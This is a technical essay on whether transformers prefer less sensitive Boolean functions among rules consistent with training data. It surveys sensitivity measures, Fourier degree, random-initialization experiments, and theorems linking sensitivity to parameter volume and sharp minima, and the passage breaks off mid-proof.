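# Do transformers adopt the less sensitive of two rules? Evidence from Boolean tasks

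## Boolean functions, sensitivity, and rules that fit the same data

A transformer is a kind of neural network that processes a sequence of symbols, and nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. It learns from labeled examples through a training procedure that adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. More than one rule usually fits all the examples, and these rules give different outputs on inputs left out of training. Which rule does the network adopt, and could someone predict this without training a network, by computing how complex each rule is?

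Boolean functions suit this question because the candidate rules form a finite set and have exact definitions. A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns a single bit. For example, parity indicates whether the number of ones is odd or even, and majority indicates whether there are more ones than zeros. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) functions. That makes 256 functions for three bits, and for twenty bits the number of functions has more than 315,000 digits.

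The measure of complexity here is sensitivity, which is roughly how often the output changes when one input bit flips. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, point out that average sensitivity can be estimated by sampling inputs and flipping bits, whereas no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function. Sensitivity also addresses a different question from most theory about transformers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories, six of which concern expressivity, meaning whether some setting of the parameters computes a given function at all. Only sensitivity concerns learnability, meaning whether training on finite data arrives at such a setting.

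### Counting the flips that change the output

Take a function f and one input string x. Flip the first bit, see whether the output changes, and flip it back. Do the same for every other bit. The number of flips that changed the output is the sensitivity of f at x:

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

For majority on three bits, the string 111 has sensitivity 0 because flipping any single bit leaves two 1s. The string 110 has sensitivity 2 because flipping either 1 changes the output to 0, while flipping the 0 leaves the output unchanged. By the same reasoning, 000 has sensitivity 0, and all six mixed strings have sensitivity 2.

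Average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all 2ⁿ strings. For three-bit majority, it is (6 × 2 + 2 × 0)/8 = 1.5. The standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014), also calls it total influence. The influence of a bit is the share of all strings on which flipping that bit changes the output, and the influences of all n bits sum to the average sensitivity. Maximum and minimum sensitivity are the largest and smallest values of s(f, x) over all strings.

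Dividing average sensitivity by n gives normalized sensitivity, which lies between 0 and 1 and can be compared across string lengths. It is the probability that flipping a randomly chosen bit of a random string changes the output. If the strings are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit, normalized sensitivity is also the fraction of edges whose ends have different labels.

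A few functions recur throughout the research. Parity has the maximum sensitivity, n, at every string because flipping any bit changes its value, so its normalized sensitivity is 1. Sparse parity (n,k) is the parity of k fixed bits out of n, and its sensitivity is k at every string. A function that copies one input bit has sensitivity 1 at every string. Both sparse parity and the copy function are juntas. A k-junta depends on at most k of its input bits. Flipping the other bits never changes its output, so its average sensitivity is at most k, a bound that sparse parity attains.

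For majority on an odd number n of bits, flipping one bit changes the outcome exactly when the other n − 1 bits split evenly. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, approximate the probability of an even split as √(2/(πn)). Summing over all n bits gives an average sensitivity of about √(2n/π), which grows with the length of the string, but much more slowly than parity's.

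At n = 40, a length that Bhattamishra and colleagues use in their experiments, the figures are these:

| Function on 40 bits | Average sensitivity | Normalized sensitivity | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Majority | 5.0 | 0.125 | 0 | 21 |
| Sparse parity (40,4) | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Single bit | 1 | 0.025 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of all bits | about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0 | 40 |

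A function's average and maximum sensitivity can be very different. The AND function, for example, returns 1 only for the string of all ones. Flipping any bit of that string changes the output, but for almost every other string no single flip does, so the average sensitivity is practically zero. Bhattamishra and colleagues sample 10,000 random strings when inputs are longer than ten bits. This estimates the average well, with a standard error of at most 0.005 for normalized sensitivity, but the sample would almost certainly miss the all-ones string, where AND reaches its maximum.

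The average also hides how sensitivity varies across inputs, so Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, use the whole sensitivity profile, which lists the number of strings with each sensitivity from 0 to n. Three-bit majority has the profile (2, 0, 6, 0), while a function that depends on only one of its three bits has the profile (0, 8, 0, 0). The single-bit function has the lower average, but it has no strings with sensitivity 0, whereas majority has exponentially many on long inputs.

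Random functions provide a baseline for these numbers. If a separate coin toss decides the label of each string, any two neighbouring strings have different labels with probability 1/2, so the expected normalized sensitivity is exactly 1/2. The spread around that value is tiny because the cube has so many edges. At n = 20 there are about 10.5 million, and the standard deviation is roughly 0.00015. Nearly all Boolean functions therefore have normalized sensitivity very close to 1/2, although most named functions are exceptions. A network that chose uniformly at random from all Boolean functions would almost always land near 1/2, so a value well below that is evidence of a bias.

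### Every function as a sum of parities

A second description of the same functions explains why sensitivity and another popular measure, degree, are related. It is easier to state when bits take the values +1 and −1, with −1 standing for a one. The parity of a set of bits is then just their product: +1 if the set contains an even number of −1s, and −1 if it contains an odd number. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of such products, in exactly one way:

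f(x) = Σ w(S) · (product of the bits in S), summed over all 2ⁿ subsets S of the positions

This is the Fourier expansion of f. The weight w(S) is the average, over all inputs, of f(x) times the parity of S, so it measures how closely f tracks that parity. If f only takes the values +1 and −1, the squared weights add up to 1. Majority on three bits, for instance, is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

with four weights of size 1/2, whose squares are 1/4 each.

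The link to sensitivity comes from asking what a flip does to the sum. Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every product that contains xᵢ and leaves the others alone. Half the difference between f(x) and f(x with bit i flipped) is therefore the part of the sum made up of sets containing i. For a function with outputs ±1, that half-difference is 0 when the flip is harmless and ±1 when it matters, so the average of its square is the influence of bit i. Different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, which makes the cross terms vanish on averaging. What remains is the sum of w(S)² over the sets S that contain i. Now add this up over all n bits. A set with three members turns up three times, a set with five members five times, and the total is

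average sensitivity = Σ |S| · w(S)²

where |S| is the number of bits in S. O'Donnell and Tan read this as an average degree: the typical size of the parities that make up f, with squared weights as the probabilities. Three-bit majority has three parities of size 1 and one of size 3, so the identity gives 3 × (1/4 × 1) + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5, in agreement with the direct count.

The degree of a function is the size of the largest parity with a nonzero weight. Three-bit majority has degree 3. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) ranks rules by a finer measure, the degree profile, which lists the total squared weight on parities of each size, from largest to smallest. The profile of three-bit majority is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) for sizes 3, 2, 1 and 0, where size 0 is the constant term. The first entry where two profiles differ determines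 their order.

Average sensitivity and the degree profile use the same squared weights and often agree on which of two functions is simpler, but they can disagree. The AND of three bits has a squared weight of 1/16 on the parity of all three, which is enough for the degree profile to rank it as more complex than the two-bit parity x₁x₂. Yet its average sensitivity is only 0.75, against 2 for x₁x₂. The degree profile gives absolute priority to the largest parities, however small their weight, whereas average sensitivity trades off size against weight. Maximum sensitivity behaves more like degree here. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that it is never less than the square root of the degree, so a high degree guarantees at least one very sensitive input, though not a high average sensitivity, as AND shows.

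Networks do not output bits. They output real numbers, which a threshold turns into labels, and the definition of sensitivity needs a small extension to cover them. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, replace the count of changed outputs by a sum of squared changes:

s(f, x) = ¼ Σ (f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))², summed over the n positions

A full change from +1 to −1 has a square of 4, so the factor of ¼ makes it count as one flip, and on functions with outputs ±1 the two definitions coincide. The function that returns the mean of all the bits has average sensitivity 1/n by this definition, because each flip moves the output by only 2/n. The Fourier identity holds unchanged. (Hahn and Rofin also put the sensitivity of majority at n on nearly balanced strings. The maximum in the table above follows the count by Kövér and colleagues, which is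 about half that and is correct.)

### Rules that agree on every training example

A rule is consistent with a training set if it gives the right label for every example in it. Abbe and colleagues call such a rule an interpolator. If the training set contains m different n-bit strings, 2^(2ⁿ − m) Boolean functions are consistent with it, because each unseen string can take either label. That number remains huge even when the training set is large. Bhattamishra and colleagues, for example, train on 30,000 strings of 40 bits, about one in every 37 million possible strings.

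The smallest interesting case has two bits. Suppose that x₁ is +1 in every training example, x₂ varies, and the label always equals x₂. The rules "output x₂" and "output x₁x₂" both fit, since multiplying by +1 changes nothing, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. They give opposite answers whenever x₁ = −1, which never occurs in training. The average sensitivity is 1 for x₂ and 2 for x₁x₂.

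These are not the only consistent rules. There are two unseen strings, hence four ways to label them:

| Rule | Output at x₁ = −1, x₂ = +1 | Output at x₁ = −1, x₂ = −1 | Average sensitivity | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | −1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ if x₁ = +1, otherwise +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ if x₁ = +1, otherwise −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Average sensitivity rules out x₁x₂ as the simplest candidate but leaves the other three tied. The degree profile breaks the tie, because x₂ has the lowest one. Abbe and colleagues define the min-degree interpolator as the rule with the lowest degree profile among those that fit the data, and show that exactly one always exists if outputs may be any real number. In their experiments, encoder-only transformers tended towards this rule.

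With real-valued outputs, different functions minimize average sensitivity and the degree profile. Any blend a·x₂ + (1 − a)·x₁x₂ fits the training data, and its average sensitivity, a² + 2(1 − a)², reaches its minimum of 2/3 at a = 2/3. A learner that strictly minimized average sensitivity would therefore keep some of x₁x₂, while one that strictly minimized the degree profile would drop it. After thresholding, both would label the unseen strings as x₂ does, so an experimenter who recorded only the labels could not tell them apart.

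Two rules that fit the training data can differ in sensitivity only through flips that start or end at an unseen string. When a flip leads from one training string to another, both rules give the correct label at each end, so either both change their output or neither does. In this example, the extra unit of sensitivity in x₁x₂ comes entirely from flips of x₁, and no two training strings differ only in x₁. The training labels therefore don't favor the less sensitive rule. If the network does, that preference comes from the architecture, the initial parameter values, or the way training adjusts the parameters.

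### What a transformer and an LSTM do with a bit string

Most of the experiments use a transformer encoder, the variant in which every position can use information from every other. The network turns each bit into a vector of numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the bit's position. It then applies a stack of layers. For each position, an operation called attention scores every position in the string, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the linearly transformed vectors. A small feedforward network processes the result at each position separately, and layer normalization rescales it to a standard size. The network computes its answer from the final vector at a single position, often that of an extra symbol added to the string for this purpose.

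Because attention takes averages, the effect of one bit among many can easily be diluted. Hahn and Rofin cite earlier proofs that, in a transformer without layer normalization, flipping one of n input bits changes the output at any other position by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Layer normalization can magnify this small difference.

Transformers are usually compared with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads the string one bit at a time and updates a vector of numbers, its memory, after each bit. The final vector determines the label. Parity suits this design because the network only has to store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a one. Sparse parity suits it less well, as Bhattamishra and colleagues note, because the network must also track which positions count. Yet sparse parity is far less sensitive than parity. Sensitivity is a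 property of the function, regardless of which network computes it, so it cannot by itself explain why two architectures trained on the same data learn different rules.

### What a fair test of two rules needs

Testing whether a network prefers the less sensitive of two rules requires training data that both rules fit equally well. If one rule mislabels even a few examples, training penalizes it, and the result reflects fit as well as preference.

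Each rule must also be learnable alone. This can be checked by training the same network, with the same amount of data and number of steps, on examples that support only that rule. Full parity on long strings fails this check. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers could not fit even their training data on it, and they suspect an obstacle in the optimization, since suitable parameter settings exist. A simple rule would therefore win against parity, but this would not be evidence that transformers prefer less sensitive rules when they can learn both.

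The measurement has to use inputs on which the rules disagree. In the two-bit example, both rules would score 100 percent on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data, so that test could not distinguish them. On strings with x₁ = −1, each output of the network matches exactly one of the rules, and the experimenter can count how often it matches each. An even split may come from a third rule rather than a mix of these two. For example, a network that always outputs +1 on the unseen strings matches x₂ half the time and x₁x₂ half the time.

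A test that meets all these conditions can show which rule the network prefers but may not show why. The rule x₂ is less sensitive than x₁x₂, but it also has a lower degree and depends on fewer bits, and any of these differences could explain the preference. The remaining rows of the table suggest better comparisons. The rules x₂ and "x₂ if x₁ = +1, otherwise +1" have equal average sensitivity but different degrees, so average sensitivity could not explain a consistent preference for x₂. That conditional rule and x₁x₂ both have degree 2 and use both bits, but their average sensitivities are 1 and 2. Even this pair does not isolate sensitivity completely, because the degree profiles still differ, with squared weights of 1/4 and 1 on the two-bit parity.

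## What transformers compute before training

A network with random parameters already computes a function. Thresholding its outputs on every string of n bits gives a complete table of labels before any training. If most random transformers compute functions of low sensitivity, transformers may be biased toward the less sensitive of two rules before training starts.

### Drawing transformers and LSTMs at random

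In 2022 Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled random networks in four ways. Two used wide parameter distributions, either uniform between −10 and 10 or normal with a standard deviation of 10. The other two used variants of Xavier initialization, a common way to start real training runs, which gives wider networks smaller weights. In the normal variant, the standard deviation is 1/√d for a network of width d. At width 256 that is 1/16, compared with 10 in the wide normal distribution. The input strings ranged from 5 to 200 bits, though most results used 20, and the researchers sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks for each combination of depth and width.

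When weights are drawn from a wide distribution, the transformers have sensitivity close to zero, while the LSTMs range over much higher values. Under Xavier initialization, both architectures have low sensitivity, and the transformers are only somewhat lower. The large difference between the architectures therefore depends on weights far larger than training normally starts with. Even the LSTMs with widely drawn weights tend to fall below 1/2, the sensitivity of nearly all Boolean functions, so both architectures are biased towards low sensitivity to some degree.

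Kövér and colleagues repeated the transformer half of this experiment in 2026 on strings of 100 bits. They used four initialization schemes with narrower ranges (uniform between −1 and 1, normal with standard deviation 1, and both Xavier variants) and drew 500 networks with two to six layers under each. Under all four, the great majority of strings had sensitivity at or near zero.

There are 2³² Boolean functions on five-bit strings, about 4.3 billion, which is few enough to search for a particular one. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled 10 million small LSTMs (two layers, width 8) with uniformly drawn parameters, and about 1 in 30,000 computed parity, some 140,000 times the rate expected from choosing uniformly among all the functions. None of 10 million transformers computed it. A uniform choice would almost certainly miss parity in that many attempts too, with an expected count of 0.002,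 so the sample cannot show that transformers compute parity less often than chance. With 95 percent confidence, their rate is below about 1 in 3 million, roughly a hundredth of the LSTMs' rate.

Transformers and recurrent networks both compute highly sensitive functions more often as they get deeper, but when weights are drawn uniformly, even twelve-layer transformers do so much less often than single-layer recurrent networks. Normalized sensitivity falls in transformers as width or input length grows, whereas in LSTMs it changes little with width and remains high for inputs of up to 200 bits.

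The reason random transformers behave this way is not settled. Bhattamishra and colleagues inspected the attention weights and found something close to hard attention, in which a position takes information only from the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many. Earlier proofs show that hard-attention transformers can compute only functions that AND/OR circuits of fixed depth can compute, and those functions have low average sensitivity. This explanation fits the wide draws, because large weights produce large differences between attention scores, but it fits Xavier initialization less well. Xavier's smaller weights make attention more even, so the better explanation there is probably that averaging dilutes each bit.

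The same team compared sensitivity with three other measures of complexity on 200,000 random networks with seven-bit inputs: the size of the smallest logical expression for the function (an OR of ANDs), the entropy of its labels, and the critical sample ratio, which is the share of strings with at least one neighbour of the opposite label. All three correlate with sensitivity, but each can differ from it.

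Entropy measures only how evenly a function divides the strings between the two labels. If a fraction p of strings has the rarer label, normalized sensitivity cannot exceed 2p, so a network that gives 99 percent of strings the same label scores at most 0.02, regardless of which strings are the exceptions. Some of the sensitivity scores near zero may therefore come from almost constant networks rather than simple but balanced rules like majority, and average sensitivity alone cannot distinguish the two.

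The critical sample ratio is 1 for parity and for a function that copies a single bit. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives the share of strings with sensitivity 0, a quantity that matters in the theory of random transformers.

### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks are interesting here only if they help predict trained ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues make the connection through Bayes' rule. Let P(f) be the probability that a random network computes the function f. Now imagine drawing random networks and discarding every one that mislabels a training example. The survivors compute consistent rules only, and the share of them that computes a consistent rule f is

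P(f | data) = P(f) / (sum of P over all consistent rules)

Nobody trains networks with this filter, because almost none would survive it. But suppose gradient training arrives at each rule about as often as the filter would. The odds between two consistent rules would then be the same as before training, because the denominator is the same for both. In the two-bit example where x₁ is +1 in every training string, the odds of x₂ against x₁x₂ would be P(x₂)/P(x₁x₂), regardless of the number of training examples.

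The argument requires P(f) to be larger for the less sensitive of two particular rules, but the random draws support this only on average. Functions of low sensitivity are a tiny minority of all Boolean functions, yet most random transformers compute one, so a typical low-sensitivity function has a far higher P(f) than a typical function with sensitivity near 1/2. If constant functions account for most of the random draws, training data with both labels rules out most of those draws, and the proportions among the rest could be quite different. Apart from the parity count at five bits, the published experiments do not measure the ratio of P(f) between the candidate rules, which is the ratio the argument depends on.

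P(f) also depends on design choices. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for small feedforward networks and measured the complexity of the resulting functions on real-valued inputs by their frequencies, polynomial order and compressibility. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, computed simple functions at every depth and weight size. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Layer normalization removed the dependence on weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal values with one another, as attention does, raised it. Transformers with random weights also produced simple sequences, and changing their components changed how simple the sequences were. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) gives further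 evidence, from trained feedforward networks, that the bias towards simplicity comes from particular design choices, above all the activation function. The claim that transformers favour simple functions therefore applies to transformers with the usual design.

Discarding the networks that mislabel an example is harmless if the labels are correct and training reaches zero error. If some labels are wrong, this filter would discard a network that computes the true rule, because its outputs don't match those labels. Yet Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers that learned the true rule from noisy labels, at least for a while, so the filter does not describe those runs. It also does not describe training on long-string parity, where transformers fail to fit the data.

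In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a Boolean target to test whether gradient training resembles the filter. They compared how often two variants of stochastic gradient descent found individual functions with how often approximate sampling from the zero-error parameters found them. They found that the frequencies were close, but noted possible cases of divergence.

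In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger scale. For each experiment they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each one after its first pass through the training data without an error, and identified its function by the labels it gave to a test set. They estimated P(f | data) with Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact only for infinitely wide networks. These estimates agreed well with how often training produced each function for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, on images, film reviews and a small ionosphere dataset.

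This is good evidence for a rough version of the claim, but it has gaps that matter for the two-rule question. None of the networks were transformers. Mingard and colleagues also discarded runs that never reached zero training error, so the agreement covers only networks that fit the data. The probabilities P(f | data) in their experiments range over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so two methods can agree closely on that scale and still disagree by a factor of ten on a given function. The experiments also showed smaller differences that varied with the optimizer and the batch size. Such differences could reverse the outcome if one rule is only three times more probable than the other in random networks, though they hardly matter if it is astronomically more probable.

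Teney and colleagues found that complexity at initialization correlated strongly with complexity after training across the architectures they tested. But they also point out that gradient descent can reach complex functions that random sampling would practically never produce, because it adjusts the weights precisely. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude only that trained transformers "could be biased" towards low sensitivity, which seems about right, since the last step of their argument relies on evidence from other architectures.

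### A weak ordering of parities in very wide transformers

Random draws show what P(f) looks like for particular networks. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead studies P(f) by proof, using the Fourier expansion. The proof replaces the softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights, with simple scaling, and lets the network's width go to infinity. A random network's outputs on all possible inputs then follow a joint normal distribution, and the kernel K(x, y) is the covariance between the outputs on the strings x and y.

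For strings of ±1s, K(x, y) depends only on how many positions x and y have in common. From this symmetry it follows that the parities are the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and that all parities of the same size k share one eigenvalue μₖ. This eigenvalue is the expected squared Fourier weight that a random network places on each parity of size k. The proposition, which relies on earlier results about kernels by Yang and Salman, orders the eigenvalues in two separate chains:

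μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ …  and  μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

The same ordering holds for the neural tangent kernel, which describes training when the parameters stay close to their initial values. A larger eigenvalue of this kernel means the transformer learns the corresponding parities faster.

Vasudeva and colleagues call this a weak spectral bias. The weakness matters for choosing between rules because the proposition does not compare even sizes with odd ones, so it does not rank x₂ (size 1) against x₁x₂ (size 2). It also allows all eigenvalues to be equal, which would spread the expected weight evenly over all 2ⁿ parities. Their average size would then be n/2 and normalized sensitivity would be 1/2, as for random functions. The proposition rules out a preference for larger parities among even sizes or among odd sizes, but it does not determine how strong the preference for smaller ones is.

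### Why functions without zero-sensitivity strings occupy no volume

The theorem Kövér and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 is stronger because it concerns almost every individual network and keeps the softmax. It requires a margin ξ, meaning the output must be at least ξ for one label and at most −ξ for the other. If flipping one bit changes the label, it must therefore move the output by at least 2ξ. The question is whether one bit among n can do that when n is large.

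Only layer normalization can undo the 1/n dilution that attention causes. At each position, it subtracts the mean from the D numbers in the vector and divides them by √(variance + ε). Programmers add the small constant ε to prevent division by zero. Whether layer normalization undoes the dilution depends on whether ε is positive.

If ε is positive, one layer can magnify a difference by a factor of at most about 1/√ε. The effect of a flip is then at most C/n for some constant C. Once n exceeds C/(2ξ), no flip changes any label, so the network computes a constant function. The number of different functions the network can compute across all parameter settings also stays below a fixed limit at every length.

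Standard software sets ε above zero, so this case covers the networks that people train, but it explains little. It excludes both majority and parity, and it applies only to very long strings. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and two layers, the bound allows a magnification of about 10⁵ for each of the two strings that a flip connects, or a combined factor of about 10¹⁰. Even if every other factor in C were 1, the argument would apply only to strings longer than about 10¹⁰/(2ξ) bits.

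With ε = 0, magnification has no upper limit, because the variance can come arbitrarily close to zero. The proof shows that this rarely happens with random parameters. It builds on a bound from Hahn and Rofin, who used it to show that sensitive functions need parameter settings that small perturbations disrupt. For a network of width D with L layers, the proof runs as follows.

1. The variance at a position is close to zero only if all D numbers there are nearly equal. Each layer adds a vector of D random biases, so near-equality requires a coincidence in D − 1 independent directions. The probability that the standard deviation falls below η is at most a constant times η^(D−1).
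2. Let η shrink slowly as the string gets longer, in proportion to n^(−ζ/(2L)), with ζ slightly below 1. Adding the small probabilities over all positions, all layers, one fixed string and its n neighbours shows that, in a sufficiently wide network, the variance very probably stays large enough everywhere.
3. Over L layers, the total magnification is then at most of order n^(ζ/2). The bound on the effect of a flip multiplies the magnifications for both strings and divides by n, which gives n^(ζ−1). This tends to zero.
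4. Once the effect falls below 2ξ, no flip of the fixed string changes its label, so the string has sensitivity 0.
5. Adding up the remaining probabilities over many strings and over all lengths gives a finite sum. By a standard result in probability, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, failures then occur at only finitely many lengths.

The theorem shows that, with probability 1, a random transformer of width D with L layers has at least n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length n. For width 64 and two layers, the exponent is 10.75. With six layers it falls to 0.25, and for width 16 and two layers it is negative, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore useful only for networks that are wide for their depth. The theorem also requires random biases. Bhattamishra and colleagues set the biases to zero in their Xavier draws. Such networks form a set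 of zero volume to which the theorem does not apply, although they also have low sensitivity in experiments.

Kövér and colleagues checked whether this simply reflects a surplus of insensitive functions among all Boolean functions. In a uniformly random function, each string has sensitivity 0 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of such strings is one, and for large n the chance of having any is about 0.63. Random transformers have such strings with probability 1, in numbers that grow with n. Experiments at 100 bits suggest that the growth is actually exponential, but this has not been proved.

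### Single-bit functions fail in the limit and succeed at 100 bits

On long enough inputs, almost no parameter setting computes a function with fewer strings of sensitivity 0 than the theorem guarantees. This excludes parity, sparse parities and single-bit functions, which have no such strings. It does not exclude the majority of five fixed bits, which has sensitivity 0 on 3/8 of strings, even though its average sensitivity is higher than that of a single-bit function (1.875 versus 1).

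Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. The results do not follow the theorem's division:

| Function on 100 bits | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Does the theorem exclude it on long inputs? | Do trained transformers compute it at 100 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | none | yes | no |
| Majority | 8.0 | 84% | no | yes |
| First bit | 1 | none | yes | yes |

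Every model they trained on the first bit learned it perfectly, and the measured sensitivities clustered at 1, the correct value. Models trained on majority also succeeded, with sensitivities near 0 and 50. Models trained on parity became more sensitive on some strings but never came close to the correct distribution of sensitivities. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers that learned a sparse parity, of 4 bits out of 40, which also contradicts a literal reading of the theorem.

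Kövér and colleagues reply that their result is asymptotic. It guarantees strings of sensitivity 0 only beyond some length, which may exceed any length used in practice. This removes the contradiction, but the theorem does not give that length, so it cannot explain why transformers already fail on parity at 100 bits while succeeding on the first bit. In their summary for the conference website, Kövér and colleagues overstate this point by writing that their framework predicts which functions are learnable and that the experiments confirm it.

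"Zero volume" refers to the set of parameter settings that keep computing the function as the strings grow without limit. At a fixed length, however, if a setting computes the first bit with some room beyond the margin, small changes to its parameters don't change the function it computes. The settings that compute the function therefore fill a region of positive volume around it, perhaps a large one at 100 bits. All these experiments train on strings of fixed length, so training only has to find such a region.

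A function can be learnable even if the parameters that compute it have zero volume, because gradient descent can end in a set of zero volume. When it fits a straight line to scattered points, for example, it converges to a single slope and intercept, which a random draw would hit with probability zero. Kövér and colleagues extend their result to trained networks using the fact that conditioning on data cannot give positive probability to a set that had none before, but they acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference. They also cite 2024 work by Buzaglo and colleagues, but it too concerns random draws. It relates the volume of parameters that compute the target to how well randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalize.

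Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority occupies positive volume, citing the successful training runs as evidence, but they have not proved that having many strings of sensitivity 0 makes a function learnable. For the three functions in the table, average sensitivity matches the outcomes at 100 bits better than the number of zero-sensitivity strings does. Transformers learn the functions with average sensitivities of 1 and 8 but fail to learn the one with an average of 100.

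## Why sensitive functions sit in sharp minima

Randomly drawn parameters almost never produce a highly sensitive function, but training might still reach one because it adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. In 2024 Hahn and Rofin studied how far the parameters of a transformer that already computes a sensitive function can move before it computes something else. On long inputs, the parameters can barely move. The transformer sits in a sharp minimum of the loss, where the error is low but rises steeply after a small step in a typical direction.

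### Parity is expressible, but a hand-built solution is fragile

Early work on parity was about whether any transformer can compute it. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that transformers with hard attention cannot. Fixing some input bits draws the attention to them, and the output then depends on only a bounded number of the unfixed bits. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output.

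Soft attention removes this obstacle. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity. It uses k/n, the fraction of ones among the n bits, which it computes with a single parameter whose correct value is 1. They varied this parameter and plotted the loss. At exactly 1 the accuracy was perfect and the loss was zero, but on either side the loss oscillated so fast that gradient descent would have trouble returning to 1. The loss oscillates because a small change in the parameter can flip the computed parity. With 50 ones among 100 bits, for example, a value of 1.02 turns the count of 50 into 51, which is odd. They also tried to train transformers on parity, without success.

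Parity can be written as one majority nested inside another, and transformers learn majority easily. Hahn and Rofin prove the folklore result that a string has an odd number of ones exactly when, for most of its ones, more than half of all the ones appear at or before that one's position. Each majority has average sensitivity of order √n, but the nested function has average sensitivity n. Any class of functions that contains majority and allows nesting therefore also contains parity, so expressibility does not distinguish the functions transformers learn from those they fail to learn.

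### How much amplification a sensitive function needs

Averaging over n positions dilutes the effect of one bit, and layer normalization can restore it. Hahn and Rofin's first main result, their Corollary 5, measures how much restoring a given function requires. Consider a transformer with L layers, H attention heads per layer and vectors of d numbers. For an input string x, take the largest factor 1/√(variance + ε) that layer normalization applies at any position in each layer, add 1, and multiply the results over all layers. Hahn and Rofin call this product Blowup(x). If the transformer computes f, then

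C · E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

Here E is the average over all 2ⁿ strings, as(f) is the average sensitivity, and H/n is a small correction for rare strings on which the argument fails. The constant C accounts for everything else that can magnify a difference, namely the sizes of the weight matrices, symbol vectors and position vectors. It depends exponentially on the matrices that produce the attention scores, except those of the first layer.

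The new part of the proof is the exception for rare strings. In the first layer, the score a position receives depends only on its own bit and on the position attending to it. A typical string contains many ones and many zeros, so no single bit can receive much of the attention, however large the weights are. But if a head gives ones a very high score, flipping any bit of the all-zeros string moves almost all the attention to that bit. Strings like this are rare enough that the bound can exclude them.

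The inequality describes a trade-off. A sensitive function requires large parameters, strong amplification, or both. For the three standard functions the right-hand side, without the correction, behaves as follows:

| Function | Right-hand side | At n = 100 | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | √(n/log n) | 4.7 | 33 |
| Majority | about 0.8/√(log n) | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Single bit | 1/√(n log n) | 0.05 | 0.003 |

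On average, only parity needs amplification that grows with input length. Majority also needs growing amplification on nearly balanced strings, where flipping one bit can change the output. A version of the bound for individual strings requires a Blowup of order n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, on such a string or its neighbours.

The inequality is also loose. C is larger than 100,000 for a network of width 128 with two heads, and Blowup is always above 1, but parity's right-hand side does not reach 100,000 until the strings are about 260 billion bits long. The inequality therefore holds automatically at any length that people train on, and only the growth of its right-hand side with n is informative.

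### Why the amplification does not survive a small change

Strong amplification depends on near-equality of the d numbers in a vector, which random parameters rarely produce and a small change to the parameters destroys. Hahn and Rofin turn this into a statement about sharpness. Write T(θ, x) for the output on string x with parameters θ, and let Δ be a change to the parameters in a random direction, of length ρ. The position vectors stay fixed. Then

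sharpness(ρ, n) = average over x and Δ of (T(θ + Δ, x) − T(θ, x))²

If the network fits its target exactly, this is the mean squared error that appears after the perturbation. Their second main result, Theorem 6, applies to networks with outputs between −1 and 1 and d > 12L:

lim(ρ→0) lim inf(n→∞) sharpness(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf(n→∞) as(T)/(2n) − L · exp(−Ω(d))

The last term is the number of layers times a quantity that shrinks exponentially with the width, so it is negligible in wide networks. The "lim inf" is the lowest value that a quantity keeps approaching as n grows. Sharpness on very long inputs is therefore at least about half the normalized sensitivity.

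The proof compares the network before and after the perturbation.

1. Because the perturbation shifts the biases at random, the amplification in each layer is, with high probability, at most of order n^(3/d).
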